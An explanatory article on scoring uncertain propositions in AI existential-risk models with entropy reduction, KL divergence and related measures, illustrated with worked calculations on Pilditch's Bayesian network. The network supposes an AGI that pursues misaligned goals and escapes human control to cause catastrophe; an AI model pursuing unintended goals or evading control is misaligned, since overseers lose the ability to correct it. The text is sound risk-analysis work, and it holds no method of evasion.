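# Ranking Uncertain Propositions in AI Risk Models by Entropy Reduction and Kullback-Leibler Divergence

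## What it means to rank propositions by information

Ranking propositions by information is a way to find which uncertain statements in a probabilistic model matter most to the question the model is meant to answer. In models of AI risk, this target question (U in the formulas below) is usually whether AI will cause a catastrophe by a stated date. Each proposition is a true-or-false statement whose truth bears on the target question. One might be that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, will be affordable to build by 2070, and another that such a system will pursue goals its makers did not intend. Forecasters often call such a proposition a crux.

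Ranking propositions by information helps researchers decide which to study first when time is limited. A risk model can hold a dozen propositions or many more, and each could take months to study. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* recommends explicit models partly because they help people who disagree communicate, and *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a thesis, describes software that turns written arguments into models, so the number of propositions may well grow faster than the time available to check them. The most debated proposition may hardly affect the target, while one that nobody has examined may account for much of the uncertainty. Information theory provides a common unit for comparing them. The ranking is based on how much less uncertain about the target one should expect to be after learning whether each proposition is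 true.

### Bayesian networks

The calculation requires a model that connects the propositions to each other, usually a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of propositions joined by arrows, with a table for each proposition. A proposition's parents are the propositions whose arrows point to it, and its table lists its probability under every combination of its parents being true or false. A root proposition has no parents, so the modeller enters its probability directly. Toby Pilditch (2022), in *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, describes a Bayesian network as "an argument map with some maths underpinning it".

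Pilditch's smallest example has two propositions, with numbers chosen purely for illustration. The root is that building an AGI is feasible and affordable by some date, at 30%. Its one arrow leads to the proposition that somebody actually builds one. If a build is feasible, the chance of this is 80%; if not, it is zero. The probability that somebody builds an AGI is then

P(built) = 0.8 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7 = 0.24

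or 24%. A person who skips the first step and answers "80%" has neglected the base rate. The second term contributes nothing here, but in other cases it matters a good deal, because it covers the ways in which the outcome could come about without the parent.

A network also allows inference against the direction of the arrows. Someone who learned that nobody had built an AGI by the date should lower the probability that a build was feasible from 30% to about 8%. *Entropy and the Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Bayesian Networks* (Scutari, 2023) gives the rule that applies in larger networks too, which is that the probability of any complete combination of answers is the product of each proposition's probability given its parents. With this rule, a modeller with eleven yes-or-no propositions does not have to estimate the probabilities of all 2,048 combinations one by one.

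### Entropy

Entropy measures how uncertain a question is. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, defined it for any set of possible outcomes. For a yes-or-no question with probability p of "yes" the definition reduces to

H(U) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

with the result in bits. Entropy reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 50% and falls to zero only when the answer is certain. For the 24% in Pilditch's example,

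H(built) = −0.24 log₂ 0.24 − 0.76 log₂ 0.76 = 0.795 bits.

Pilditch's calculation ends at 24%, and the figures in bits in this section are new calculations from the essay's inputs. The entropy curve is flat in the middle and steep near the ends, so a question at 24% still has about four fifths of the maximum uncertainty. At 2% the entropy is only 0.141 bits. No proposition can remove more uncertainty, on average, than the target has to begin with, so the scores for an unlikely catastrophe will all be small.

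Shannon placed three requirements on any measure of uncertainty and proved that only the logarithmic formula meets them all. The measure should change continuously with the probabilities. It should grow with the number of outcomes when they are equally likely. And if one choice breaks down into two successive choices, the total should be the weighted sum of the parts. So the uncertainty over three outcomes with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 has to equal that of an even split plus half that of a two-to-one split, because the second choice arises only half the time. Shannon put little weight on the proof, though, and thought the definition's real justification lay in its implications.

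For ranking, the third requirement does most of the work. It lets one divide the uncertainty about several propositions into the uncertainty about one of them and whatever remains about the others once that one is known. Shannon named the remainder conditional entropy. For a proposition c it is the average of the target's entropy after each answer, weighted by how likely the answer is:

H(U | c) = P(c) × H(U if c is true) + P(not c) × H(U if c is false).

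If a build is feasible, the target has a probability of 80% and an entropy of 0.722 bits. If it is not feasible, the target's probability and entropy are both zero. The weighted average entropy is 0.3 × 0.722 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.217 bits. Shannon also showed that, on average, knowing one thing never increases the uncertainty about another, and leaves it unchanged only when the two are independent. A particular answer can still leave a person less certain than before.

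### Kullback-Leibler divergence

Entropy depends on how evenly a belief divides between yes and no, and ignores which way it leans. A forecast of 20% and a forecast of 80% have the same entropy, although moving from one to the other is a drastic change of mind. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence registers such a change, because it compares two sets of probabilities directly. Kullback and Leibler (1951), in *On information and sufficiency*, introduced it as a generalisation of Shannon's definition of information, with an eye to how hard two statistical populations are to tell apart. If p is the probability of the target before an answer and q the probability afterwards, then

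D(q ‖ p) = q log₂ (q / p) + (1 − q) log₂ ((1 − q) / (1 − p)).

Learning that a build is feasible moves the target from 24% to 80%, and the divergence is

0.8 log₂ (0.8 / 0.24) + 0.2 log₂ (0.2 / 0.76) = 1.004 bits.

Entropy falls only slightly over the same step, from 0.795 to 0.722 bits. If the answer is that a build is not feasible, the divergence is smaller, at 0.396 bits, but entropy falls to zero.

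The quantity is also called relative entropy or information gain. *Relative entropy* (2014), a post on a mathematics blog, gives its range as zero to infinity. It is infinite when the earlier belief assigned zero probability to something the later belief allows, which is one reason for a modeller to be careful about entering 0%. The order of the two beliefs matters, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. In the example, the divergence measured backwards, from 80% to 24%, is 1.047 bits. For targets that are quantities, such as the year AGI is first built, an integral replaces the sum. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback–Leibler information* gives that general form.

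### Mutual information

Before the answer arrives, nobody knows which of the two changes of belief will take place. Mutual information is the reduction in the target's entropy that one should expect:

I(U; c) = H(U) − H(U | c).

For feasibility and building, the expected entropy reduction is 0.795 − 0.217 = 0.578 bits. The average KL divergence over the two answers, 0.3 × 1.004 + 0.7 × 0.396, is also 0.578 bits. These two averages are always equal. The expected divergence is the average of log₂ [P(U | c) / P(U)] over every combination of answers. Splitting that logarithm into a difference gives the entropy of U minus its conditional entropy, which is the expected entropy reduction. So entropy reduction and KL divergence can differ sharply for a single answer and still give a proposition the same overall score.

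Dividing mutual information by the target's entropy gives the share of maximum information, which is 73% here. Forecasters also use this form of the measure. Mutual information is the same whichever of the two propositions one learns first, so a high score shows that a proposition and the target are closely associated, but not that one causes the other.

A ranking needs at least two candidates. Pilditch's next example adds a second root proposition, that people have an incentive to build an AGI, with a probability of 60%. The chance that somebody builds an AGI is 90% if it is feasible and people have an incentive, 5% if it is feasible but they have no incentive, and zero if it is not feasible. The overall probability that somebody builds one is 16.8%, with an entropy of 0.653 bits.

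| Proposition | Probability that it is true | Built, if true | Built, if false | Mutual information | Share of maximum information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A build is feasible | 30% | 56% | 0% | 0.356 bits | 55% |
| An incentive exists | 60% | 27% | 1.5% | 0.103 bits | 16% |

Feasibility ranks first by a factor of about three and a half. A researcher who picked the most uncertain proposition would have chosen incentive, because its 60% probability is closer to an even split than feasibility's 30%. Learning that a build is feasible would make the target more uncertain, raising its entropy from 0.653 to 0.990 bits, because the target's probability would then be 56%, close to an even split. Feasibility still ranks first because the more likely answer, that a build is not feasible, would remove the uncertainty about the target.

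The scores also cannot be added together. Learning both answers would remove 0.534 bits, more than the 0.459-bit sum of the separate scores, because incentive matters only if a build is feasible. A ranking by mutual information therefore scores each proposition as if it were the only one to be investigated.

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, extended Shannon's work from measuring signals to choosing what to investigate. Lindley's measure is how much an experiment can be expected to reveal, given the experimenter's prior probabilities. In a risk model, the experiment is finding out whether a proposition is true. Lindley applied the measure to experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. A ranking in bits has the same limitation, since a bit of uncertainty about human extinction counts as much as a bit about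 a coin toss. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, still found no universal agreement on what qualifies as a valid measure of an experiment's information.

### Where the proposal for AI risk comes from

The proposal to rank AI risk propositions in this way also comes from Pilditch's essay. Pilditch, a specialist in modelling complex inference who disclaims any expertise in AI, wrote it for a competition on AI risk run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation. A later, amended version dates the original posting to 1 November 2022. Pilditch objected that people who estimate the risk often multiply a single chain of probabilities together. Such a chain leaves out propositions that have several causes, and it can count the same consideration twice when two links depend on a common parent. It can also hide assumptions inside one number. Pilditch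 instead built a Bayesian network of eleven propositions, ending in a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend.

In the closing list of future work, Pilditch suggests that measures based on entropy reduction could "rank propositions by their informational value" and so guide researchers towards the arguments and estimates that most need attention. He does not compute such a ranking in the essay, but he does make the related, looser point that a parent feeding several parts of an argument will tend to matter more than any one of its children.

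The essay cites two sources for its measures: Kullback and Leibler's paper and Nelson's *Towards a rational theory of human information acquisition* (2008), a chapter from the psychology of how people decide what to find out. That literature treats a question as a small experiment. In an example from *Experience Matters* (Nelson, McKenzie and colleagues, 2010), seeing that a person has a beard raises the probability that the person is male, and competing models assign different values to looking for the beard. The Nelson citation therefore points to a family of possible scores that includes entropy reduction.

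Pilditch leaves open whether to rank propositions by their value to the whole network or to one target proposition. Ranking by value to the whole network would require the joint entropy of all the propositions. Scutari reported in 2023 that the literature had almost no guidance on computing entropy or KL divergence for Bayesian networks, and no worked numerical examples even for networks of yes-or-no propositions. Ranking by value to one target is far easier because it takes only three numbers per proposition: the probability that the proposition is true, and the probability of the target when the proposition is true and when it is false.

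### Two kinds of sensitivity analysis

Pilditch lists the proposal under the heading "Sensitivity", a word that modellers use for two different exercises. One, which mutual information summarises, is to suppose that a proposition is true or false and see how the probability of the target changes. In the two-proposition example, learning that a build is feasible raises the chance of an AGI from 24% to 80%, and learning that it is not feasible lowers the chance to zero.

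The other is to suppose that a probability in the model is wrong. The chance of an AGI becomes 32% if the chance of feasibility should be 40% instead of 30%, and 18% if the chance of a build given feasibility should be 60% instead of 80%. Nobody has learned in either case whether a build is feasible. This kind of analysis also ranks the numbers in the tables rather than the propositions, and a single proposition with several parents can have many such numbers.

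Pilditch's essay shows how to set a proposition to "true" and see the consequences. It also reruns the network 10,000 times for every year of the forecast, drawing new values for the uncertain inputs each time. The reruns capture second-order uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what a probability in the model should be, so the essay reports its results with a margin, such as a 1.68% risk by 2070, give or take 1.25 percentage points.

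For a root proposition, one equation shows how the two exercises are related:

P(U) = P(U | not c) + P(c) × (P(U | c) − P(U | not c)).

Both depend on the final bracket, which is the gap between the target's probability if c is true and its probability if c is false. Mutual information combines that gap with the uncertainty about whether c is true. The second exercise multiplies the gap by the possible error in P(c). If the gap is 80 percentage points, each point of error in the chance of feasibility shifts the target's probability by 0.8 points.

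The results can differ completely. Pilditch imagines 100 experts whose estimates for a proposition all lie between 48% and 52%, and another 100 whose estimates run from 20% to 80%, with an average of 50% in both groups. If the proposition is that a build is feasible, and a feasible build still has an 80% chance of happening, mutual information calculated from the average is 0.610 bits for both groups, so the information ranking doesn't distinguish them. But the first group's estimates put the chance of an AGI between 38% and 42%, and the second group's put it between 16% and 64%. Better evidence about the probability would help the second group a great deal and the first only a little. This matters in practice because early research seldom gives the complete answer that mutual information assumes. Whether an AGI is affordable by 2070 may stay unknown until close to 2070, and a study published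 decades earlier can at best improve the estimate.

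## Choosing between entropy reduction, KL divergence and other measures

Entropy reduction and KL divergence give the same ranking because their expected values are always equal if the probabilities are consistent. They can differ when someone scores a single answer or uses inconsistent probabilities. Several other measures need no additional inputs but can rank the propositions differently, especially when the target is improbable.

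### Why the two measures give the same ranking

Let a stand for the answer to a proposition (true or false) and u for the outcome of the target (a catastrophe or none). Splitting the logarithm in the expected KL divergence gives

expected KL = Σₐ P(a) Σᵤ P(u | a) log₂ P(u | a) − Σᵤ [Σₐ P(a) P(u | a)] log₂ P(u).

The part before the minus sign is −H(U | c), the negative of the conditional entropy. In the other part, the square bracket averages the outcome's probability over the possible answers, which must give P(u), its probability before the answer. That part, with its minus sign, is therefore −Σᵤ P(u) log₂ P(u), which is H(U). The total is H(U) − H(U | c), the expected entropy reduction. *Finding useful questions* (Nelson, 2005), which compares ways to score a question's usefulness, treats expected KL divergence and expected entropy reduction as a single measure for this reason.

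The proof assumes that the probabilities after each answer average out to the probability before it. A Bayesian network guarantees this, but a person's estimates may not. Suppose a forecaster gives a catastrophe a 5% chance and a proposition an 8% chance of being true. The forecaster also gives the catastrophe a 50% chance if the proposition is true and a 3% chance if it is false. The last three numbers imply a 6.8% chance of catastrophe, not 5%. With these estimates, the expected KL divergence is 0.102 bits, but the expected entropy reduction is only 0.028 bits. The forecaster needs to reconcile the estimates before anyone scores them, or the choice of formula will change the result nearly fourfold.

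### Scoring a single answer

If the forecaster keeps the first three estimates, the chance of catastrophe when the proposition is false must be 1.1%. The inputs are invented, but they resemble a common case in AI risk, where an event is unlikely but would be alarming if it happened.

| Answer | Chance of this answer | Target moves from 5% to | Entropy reduction | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
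| c is true | 8% | 50% | −0.714 bits | 1.198 bits |
| c is false | 92% | 1.1% | 0.200 bits | 0.034 bits |
| Average | | 5% | 0.127 bits | 0.127 bits |

If c is true, the forecaster goes from being fairly confident that there will be no catastrophe to thinking one is as likely as not. Entropy rises from 0.286 bits to the maximum of 1 bit, so the entropy reduction is negative, while the KL divergence is large because the forecaster's belief has changed a lot. Averaged over the possible answers to c, however, the two measures are equal, at 44% of the target's entropy.

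The difference between the two scores for a single answer has a simple form. If the answer moves the target from p to q, then

KL divergence − entropy reduction = (q − p) log₂ [(1 − p) / p].

For a target with a 5% probability, the logarithm is 4.25, so an answer that raises the risk by ten percentage points makes the two measures differ by 0.42 bits. For a 50% target, the logarithm is zero and the two measures agree on every answer. Nelson gives an example closer to 50%, in which every creature on an imaginary planet is either a "glom" or a "fizo". A creature has a 70% chance of being a glom, and learning that it drinks tea lowers this to 58%. This answer has an entropy reduction of −0.099 bits and a KL divergence of 0.044 bits.

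KL divergence and entropy reduction are easy to confuse. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a report from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses expected KL divergence to score questions about AI risk. Its footnote 72 equates KL divergence with entropy reduction when a question resolves positively. This is wrong for a positive answer alone, as the first row of the table shows. The error does not affect the scoring method, which averages over both answers, but a reader who applied the footnote to a single event could mistake an alarming discovery for one with negative value.

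KL divergence is better for measuring how much one piece of news changed a person's mind, and entropy reduction is better for tracking how much uncertainty is left. As Nelson points out, the KL divergence of an answer is never negative, whereas entropy reductions add up over successive answers. Suppose the forecaster learns that c is true and goes from 5% to 50%, then learns something reassuring and returns to 5%. The entropy reductions are −0.714 and +0.714 bits, which cancel. The KL divergences are 1.198 and 0.714 bits, which total 1.912 bits even though the forecaster has returned to the original belief.

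### Direction, units and scale

Because KL divergence is not symmetric, the equality with entropy reduction holds only for D(after ‖ before). This direction also matches how McCaslin and colleagues describe the value of a question, as the expected gain in log score on the target. The log score is the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster whose probability has moved from p to q expects to score q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q) by reporting q, and q log₂ p + (1 − q) log₂ (1 − p) by reporting p. The expected gain from reporting q instead of p is the difference, D(q ‖ p).

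Reversing the direction of the KL divergence lowers the average in the example from 0.127 to 0.107 bits, which is no longer the mutual information. The reversed score is also infinite whenever an answer would rule out the catastrophe completely. This is a real problem for AI risk models, since many contain propositions that must be true for the catastrophe to happen.

The choice of units does not affect the ranking or the shares, because changing the base of the logarithm multiplies every score by the same constant. Nelson uses base 2, which gives bits, while *Generalized Information Theory Meets Human Cognition* (Crupi, Nelson and colleagues, 2018) uses natural logarithms, which give nats. One bit is 0.693 nats, so the score of 0.127 bits is 0.088 nats.

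Dividing by the target's entropy matters more when several people supply the numbers. McCaslin and colleagues imagine a forecaster who puts the catastrophe at one in a million. That forecaster can assign at most a one-in-a-thousand chance to learning something that would raise the estimate to 0.1%. A perfectly informative answer is worth only about 0.00002 bits to this forecaster, compared with 0.286 bits to someone who starts at 5%, so an average of raw scores would mostly reflect the more worried person's views. Dividing by the entropy, which is the maximum possible score, puts each person's score on a scale from 0% to 100%.

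The division reduces the effect of the starting belief but doesn't remove it. Suppose a more sceptical forecaster puts the catastrophe at 0.5% and agrees that c has an 8% chance and would multiply the risk by ten. The raw score is 0.011 bits, less than a tenth of the other forecaster's 0.127. The shares are much closer, at 25% and 44%, but still differ. The division doesn't change the order of one person's ranking, because every score is divided by the same number.

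### Rival measures

Other measures define uncertainty, or a change of belief, without logarithms. For a yes-or-no target U, the easiest way to compare them is by the gap g = P(U | c) − P(U | not c).

Variance reduction replaces entropy with P(U) × (1 − P(U)), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome. The expected reduction is

variance reduction = P(c) × P(not c) × g².

The expected reduction in the target's variance equals the expected squared change in its probability, just as the expected reduction in entropy equals the expected KL divergence of the updated distribution from the original.

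Impact is the expected absolute change in the target's probability:

impact = 2 × P(c) × P(not c) × |g|.

In the example it is 7.2 percentage points. Nelson proved that, for a given target, ranking propositions by impact gives the same order as ranking them by how much more often each is true in one outcome than in the other. Earlier researchers had seen people use this difference as a rule of thumb and assumed it was only a shortcut.

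Probability gain measures how much an answer would improve one's chance of guessing the outcome correctly:

probability gain = expected value of max(q, 1 − q) − max(p, 1 − p),

where p is the target's probability before the answer and q its probability afterwards. For a 5% catastrophe the best guess is "no", which is right 95% of the time. If no answer can push the risk past 50%, the best guess will still be "no" whatever one learns. Its chance of being right will then be 1 − q, and since q averages out to p, the expected chance stays at 95%. The probability gain is exactly zero. Every proposition of this kind ties for last place, including one that could raise the risk from 5% to 49%.

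The next table compares three invented propositions for a target with a probability of 5%. The warning sign is proposition c from the earlier example. The alarm is rarer, but if it occurred, a catastrophe would be very likely. The catastrophe cannot happen without the precondition.

| Proposition | Chance it is true | Catastrophe if true | Catastrophe if false | Entropy reduction | Variance reduction | Impact | Probability gain |
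|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | 8% | 50% | 1.1% | 0.127 bits | 0.0176 | 7.2 points | 0 |
| Alarm | 2% | 90% | 3.3% | 0.074 bits | 0.0147 | 3.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Precondition | 25% | 20% | 0% | 0.106 bits | 0.0075 | 7.5 points | 0 |

Each of the four measures produces a different order. Entropy reduction and variance reduction rank the warning sign first, impact ranks the precondition first, and probability gain ranks the alarm first. Variance reduction squares the change in probability, so it favours rare, drastic changes and places the alarm well above the precondition. Entropy reduction places the precondition above the alarm because the precondition has a 75% chance of turning out false, which would remove all the uncertainty. Impact gives no extra weight to reaching certainty, but it counts the precondition's frequent five-point drop in full.

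Nelson tested how often the measures disagree on the order of questions by generating 10,000 random cases for each number of candidate questions from two to twenty, with the target's probability set at 50%. The measures disagreed in 7% of cases with two questions, in most cases with six and in more than 99% with fifteen. We should therefore expect some conflict when ranking a dozen propositions in a risk model, although these figures include disagreements with diagnosticity, a measure that Nelson later rejected.

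Bayesian diagnosticity scores an answer by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the answer is under one outcome than under the other. A question's diagnosticity is the average over its answers. Any answer that rules out an outcome has an infinite ratio, so the question gets an infinite score however unlikely that answer is. Nelson illustrates the problem with observations of about 500 passers-by on a university campus. No man wore a skirt, so asking about skirts has infinite diagnosticity, yet it allows a correct guess of a person's gender only 52% of the time. Asking about hair length has a finite score but allows a correct guess 93% of the time. In an AI risk model, diagnosticity would give every precondition the same infinite score, so it could not rank them.

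Nelson also used a computer search to find the strongest conflicts between each pair of measures. Entropy reduction, impact and probability gain conflicted only moderately. In one case with a 70% target, the first question scored 0.221 bits and 15.8 points of impact, while the second scored 0.160 bits and 21.1 points. On a scale from 0 to 100, the strongest conflict found between entropy reduction and impact fell from about 40 for a 70% target to under 6 for a 99.5% target. This is weak evidence that the choice of measure stops mattering for rare events, because the scale depends on absolute differences in score, and all the scores shrink as the outcome becomes nearly certain. Two measures can still order the propositions differently, as they do in the table above.

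### One family of entropies

Crupi and colleagues show that several of these measures are special cases of one formula, which Sharma and Mittal published in 1975. It defines entropy with two adjustable numbers, an order r and a degree t:

entropy = [1 − (Σᵤ P(u)^r)^((t − 1)/(r − 1))] / (t − 1).

Sharma-Mittal entropy of order r and degree t equals twice the variance of a yes-or-no target when r = t = 2. It becomes Shannon entropy, in nats, as r and t both approach 1. When t = 2 and r grows without limit, it becomes the probability of guessing wrongly, whose expected reduction is probability gain. Impact scores a change of belief directly, rather than as a reduction in a fixed measure of uncertainty.

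The order r controls how much the measure discounts improbable outcomes. At r = 0, only the number of possible outcomes counts, so a 5% catastrophe and a 50% catastrophe are equally uncertain, and a proposition has value only if it could rule out an outcome. The precondition in the table would score highly and the other two propositions would score zero. At the other extreme, only the most probable outcome counts, so the measure ignores the catastrophe until it becomes more likely than not. Shannon entropy, at r = 1, discounts a rare catastrophe less than variance does, at r = 2. For AI risk, r is the main consideration in choosing a measure, because the model exists to study an improbable outcome.

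The degree t controls how much extra value a measure assigns to answering a question completely. Crupi and colleagues illustrate this with a playing card drawn at random. Learning the suit completely answers the question for someone who wants to know only the suit, but not for someone who wants to know the exact card. At degree 1, which includes Shannon entropy, learning the suit is worth the same to both people. At higher degrees, it is worth more to the person who wants only the suit.

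Every measure in the family is additive, which helps with planning. The value of learning two answers equals the value of learning one plus the expected value of learning the other once the first is known. In Pilditch's two-proposition example, learning both answers is worth 0.534 bits, of which 0.356 come from feasibility and 0.178 from incentive once feasibility is known. According to Crupi and colleagues, Nelson (2008) considers this property important and highly desirable. Impact is not additive, because a later answer can reverse an earlier change of belief.

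However, some members of the family can give a question a negative expected value, so that an irrelevant question ranks above a relevant one. According to Crupi and colleagues, t must be at least 2 − 1/r to prevent this. Shannon entropy, variance and the probability of error all satisfy this condition.

Crupi and colleagues also searched for conflicts between measures, using targets with three possible outcomes. Shannon entropy and variance conflicted only mildly. In the case they report, the outcomes start with probabilities of 50%, 14% and 36%. One test always leaves one outcome at 72% and the others at 14% each, and is better by variance. The other test always eliminates one outcome and leaves the remaining two at 50% each, and is better by Shannon entropy. The conflict between Shannon entropy and probability gain was about twice as strong.

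### Evidence from experiments, and what it means for rare catastrophes

Psychologists have studied which measure best describes how people choose questions. In a 1988 study by Baron, Beattie and Hershey, people rated medical tests for a patient who had one of three diseases, with probabilities of 64%, 24% and 12%. One test always ruled out one of the two less likely diseases but left the first as the best guess, so its probability gain was zero. People still rated it 34 out of 100 on average, and the researchers called this kind of response "information bias". Nelson reanalysed the study and calculated that the test would remove 0.350 bits of uncertainty. People were right to value the test by that measure, so whether they showed a bias depends on the measure used.

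In Nelson's experiment, 148 students ranked four questions by how useful they were for telling gloms from fizos, which were equally likely. Of these rankings, 32% exactly matched the order given by entropy reduction, 27% matched the order given by both impact and probability gain, and none matched the order given by diagnosticity. A random ranking would match any particular order one time in 24 (the paper mistakenly gives one in 16, which understates the strength of the result). The experiment gives good reason to reject diagnosticity as a description of how people rank questions, but it does little to show which of the other measures fits best.

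Nelson and colleagues then designed an experiment to separate these measures. Participants learned to classify pictures of plankton into two species from the eye and the claw, over hundreds of trials with immediate feedback. Afterwards they could uncover only one of the two features before each guess. In two of the four versions, one feature had the higher probability gain while the other had the higher entropy reduction and impact. In both of these versions, 82% of participants mostly chose the feature with the higher probability gain. But when people received the same probabilities as written percentages, only 27% in one version and 30% in the other preferred that feature, and most preferred the one with the higher entropy reduction.

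Crupi and colleagues found a similar split across a larger set of results. Measures of high order, which resemble probability gain, fitted eight scenarios in which people had learned from experience, while a wide range of measures, including Shannon entropy, fitted thirteen in which people had read the probabilities. AI risk forecasters are more like the people who read the probabilities, since nobody can learn the frequency of AI catastrophes from repeated trials with feedback.

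These experiments are not good evidence about which measure to use for a rare catastrophe. The less common plankton species made up 30% of the population, and even the rarest disease had a 12% chance. More importantly, the experiments recorded what people choose to look at, not what they ought to investigate. Nelson and colleagues say that probability gain is by definition the right measure when every correct guess earns the same reward and every wrong guess the same penalty. AI risk does not meet this condition, because wrongly expecting safety could do far more harm than wrongly expecting a catastrophe.

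The case for entropy reduction rests on how it treats small probabilities. Cutting a risk estimate from 5% to 0.5% and cutting one from 50% to 45.5% are both changes of 4.5 percentage points, so variance and impact score them equally. The KL divergence is about 0.050 bits for the first and 0.006 bits for the second, because the first is a tenfold revision and the second a slight one. If the purpose is to learn how far an estimate might be from the truth in relative terms, it is reasonable to score the first change higher.

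Entropy reduction's sensitivity to differences between small probabilities can also be a drawback. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention may care about percentage points of risk. Impact is then easier to interpret, and the gain from making a better choice is even more relevant. Entropy reduction also depends on the modeller being able to distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk, which barely matters for variance. Modellers can reasonably rank propositions by mutual information, then calculate variance reduction and impact from the same inputs. If a proposition's rank changes sharply between measures, they can check whether the change comes from a rare but drastic answer or from a likely answer that would rule the catastrophe out.

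## Computing a ranking from a published AI risk network

Ranking the propositions in a network requires every number in its probability tables. Few AI risk models supply these numbers, because Bayesian networks remain underexplored for managing AI risk, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). Pilditch's essay, *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, prints all the tables for its network, which is small enough to work through by hand. The scores below are new calculations from those tables.

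The ranking comes from a single model whose inputs date from 2022 and are not current estimates. In the amended 2023 version, Pilditch thought that several inputs had probably risen since the original posting, above all the chance that an AGI would be feasible to build, because GPT models had developed so quickly.

### The eleven propositions

The network has five root propositions, each with a probability for 2070.

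| Root proposition | Probability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Viable design | 65% | Somebody has a design for an AGI that can plan and understand its situation well enough to pursue misaligned goals and evade control |
| Feasible build | 65% | The necessary computing power exists and is affordable |
| Opacity | 50% | The people deploying the AGI cannot understand its full capabilities |
| Blindness | 40% | They do not understand the system they are putting it into well enough to notice misuse or loss of control |
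| Susceptibility | 20% | That system gives an AGI enough "levers" to cause an existential catastrophe |

Pilditch based the two 65% figures on earlier analyses of AI risk. The other three are assumptions, and the essay gives arguments for both higher and lower values. It recommends more research on susceptibility in particular.

Five intermediate propositions connect the roots to the target:

- A misaligned goal is impossible without a viable design. With one, its probability is 80% if the people deploying the AGI are blind to their system and 60% if they are not.
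- Escape from human control has the same parents and the same probabilities.
- Power to cause a catastrophe is certain if the design is viable and the system is susceptible, and impossible otherwise.
- An incentive to build and deploy an AGI has a probability of 80% if the AGI is opaque. If people can see what it is like, the probability depends on what they see, and falls to 1% for an AGI that has misaligned goals and can escape control.
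- An AGI can be built only if there is a viable design and a build is feasible. The probability is then 95% with an incentive and 50% without one.

The target proposition is that a misaligned AGI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. This requires that an AGI is built, has power, has a misaligned goal and can escape control. If all four conditions hold, the probability of catastrophe is 95% with an incentive to deploy the AGI and 10% without one. The 10% accounts for somebody deploying it by mistake or out of malice. Pilditch compares the structure to a criminal case, in which power is the means, the misaligned goal is the motive and escape from control is the opportunity.

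The tables contain 73 probabilities, many of them zeros that follow from logic.

### Calculating one score

The calculation starts with the probability of the target before anyone learns anything. Suppose the design is viable. The chance that the AGI both has a misaligned goal and can escape control is

0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.472.

The first term covers the case where blindness is true, and the second covers the case where it is false. Multiplying the overall probabilities of the two propositions, 68% each, would give 0.462, which is slightly too low because blindness makes both more likely.

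Now suppose that the AGI has power, a misaligned goal and the ability to escape, and that a build is feasible. If it is opaque, the chance that somebody builds it and it causes a catastrophe is

0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.732.

If it is not opaque, the incentive has a probability of only 1%, and the same calculation gives 0.059. The average is 0.395. Multiplying by the probabilities of a viable design, a feasible build and a susceptible system gives

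P(U) = 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.2 × 0.472 × 0.395 = 0.0158

or 1.58%. The essay's own simulation, which varies the inputs, gives 1.68%. The entropy of a 1.58% target is 0.117 bits, and this is the most that any set of answers could remove.

To score susceptibility, one fixes it as true and recalculates. The factor of 0.2 becomes 1, so the target's probability rises to 7.88%, with an entropy of 0.398 bits. Fixing susceptibility as false makes power impossible, so the target's probability and entropy are both zero. The expected entropy reduction is then

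I(U; susceptibility) = 0.1169 − (0.2 × 0.398 + 0.8 × 0) = 0.0373 bits,

which is 32% of the maximum. The expected KL divergence is the same, as it must be. A true answer has a divergence of 0.095 bits and a false one 0.023 bits. Because the false answer is four times as likely, the two contribute almost equally to the score.

Propositions further down the network need a little more care, because learning one of them also changes the probabilities of its parents. If somebody has built an AGI, for example, a viable design must have existed. Seven of the ten propositions offer a shortcut, because the catastrophe cannot happen unless they are true. For these,

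P(U | c) = P(U) / P(c),

and P(U | not c) is zero. The probability that somebody builds an AGI is 32.2%, so the target's probability given that they do is 1.58 / 32.2, or 4.9%. Only opacity, incentive and blindness need the longer calculation.

### The full ranking

| Proposition | Probability that it is true | Catastrophe if true | Catastrophe if false | Mutual information (bits) | Share of maximum information |
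|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 13% | 12.1% | 0% | 0.0477 | 41% |
| Susceptibility | 20% | 7.9% | 0% | 0.0373 | 32% |
| AGI built | 32% | 4.9% | 0% | 0.0262 | 22% |
| Misaligned goal | 44% | 3.6% | 0% | 0.0188 | 16% |
| Escape from control | 44% | 3.6% | 0% | 0.0188 | 16% |
| Viable design | 65% | 2.4% | 0% | 0.0099 | 8.5% |
| Feasible build | 65% | 2.4% | 0% | 0.0099 | 8.5% |
| Opacity | 50% | 2.9% | 0.2% | 0.0099 | 8.5% |
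| Incentive | 66% | 2.2% | 0.3% | 0.0046 | 4.0% |
| Blindness | 40% | 2.1% | 1.2% | 0.0010 | 0.8% |

Susceptibility is the most informative root, with nearly four times the score of the next one. This supports Pilditch's recommendation to study it, although Pilditch didn't calculate any scores in the essay. The seven necessary propositions appear in order from least to most probable, which is due as much to the model's structure as to the facts about AI.

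Opacity is the most uncertain proposition in the network, with a probability of exactly 50%, but it scores only about a quarter as much as susceptibility. It would have ranked first if propositions were chosen for study by how evenly opinion is divided on them.

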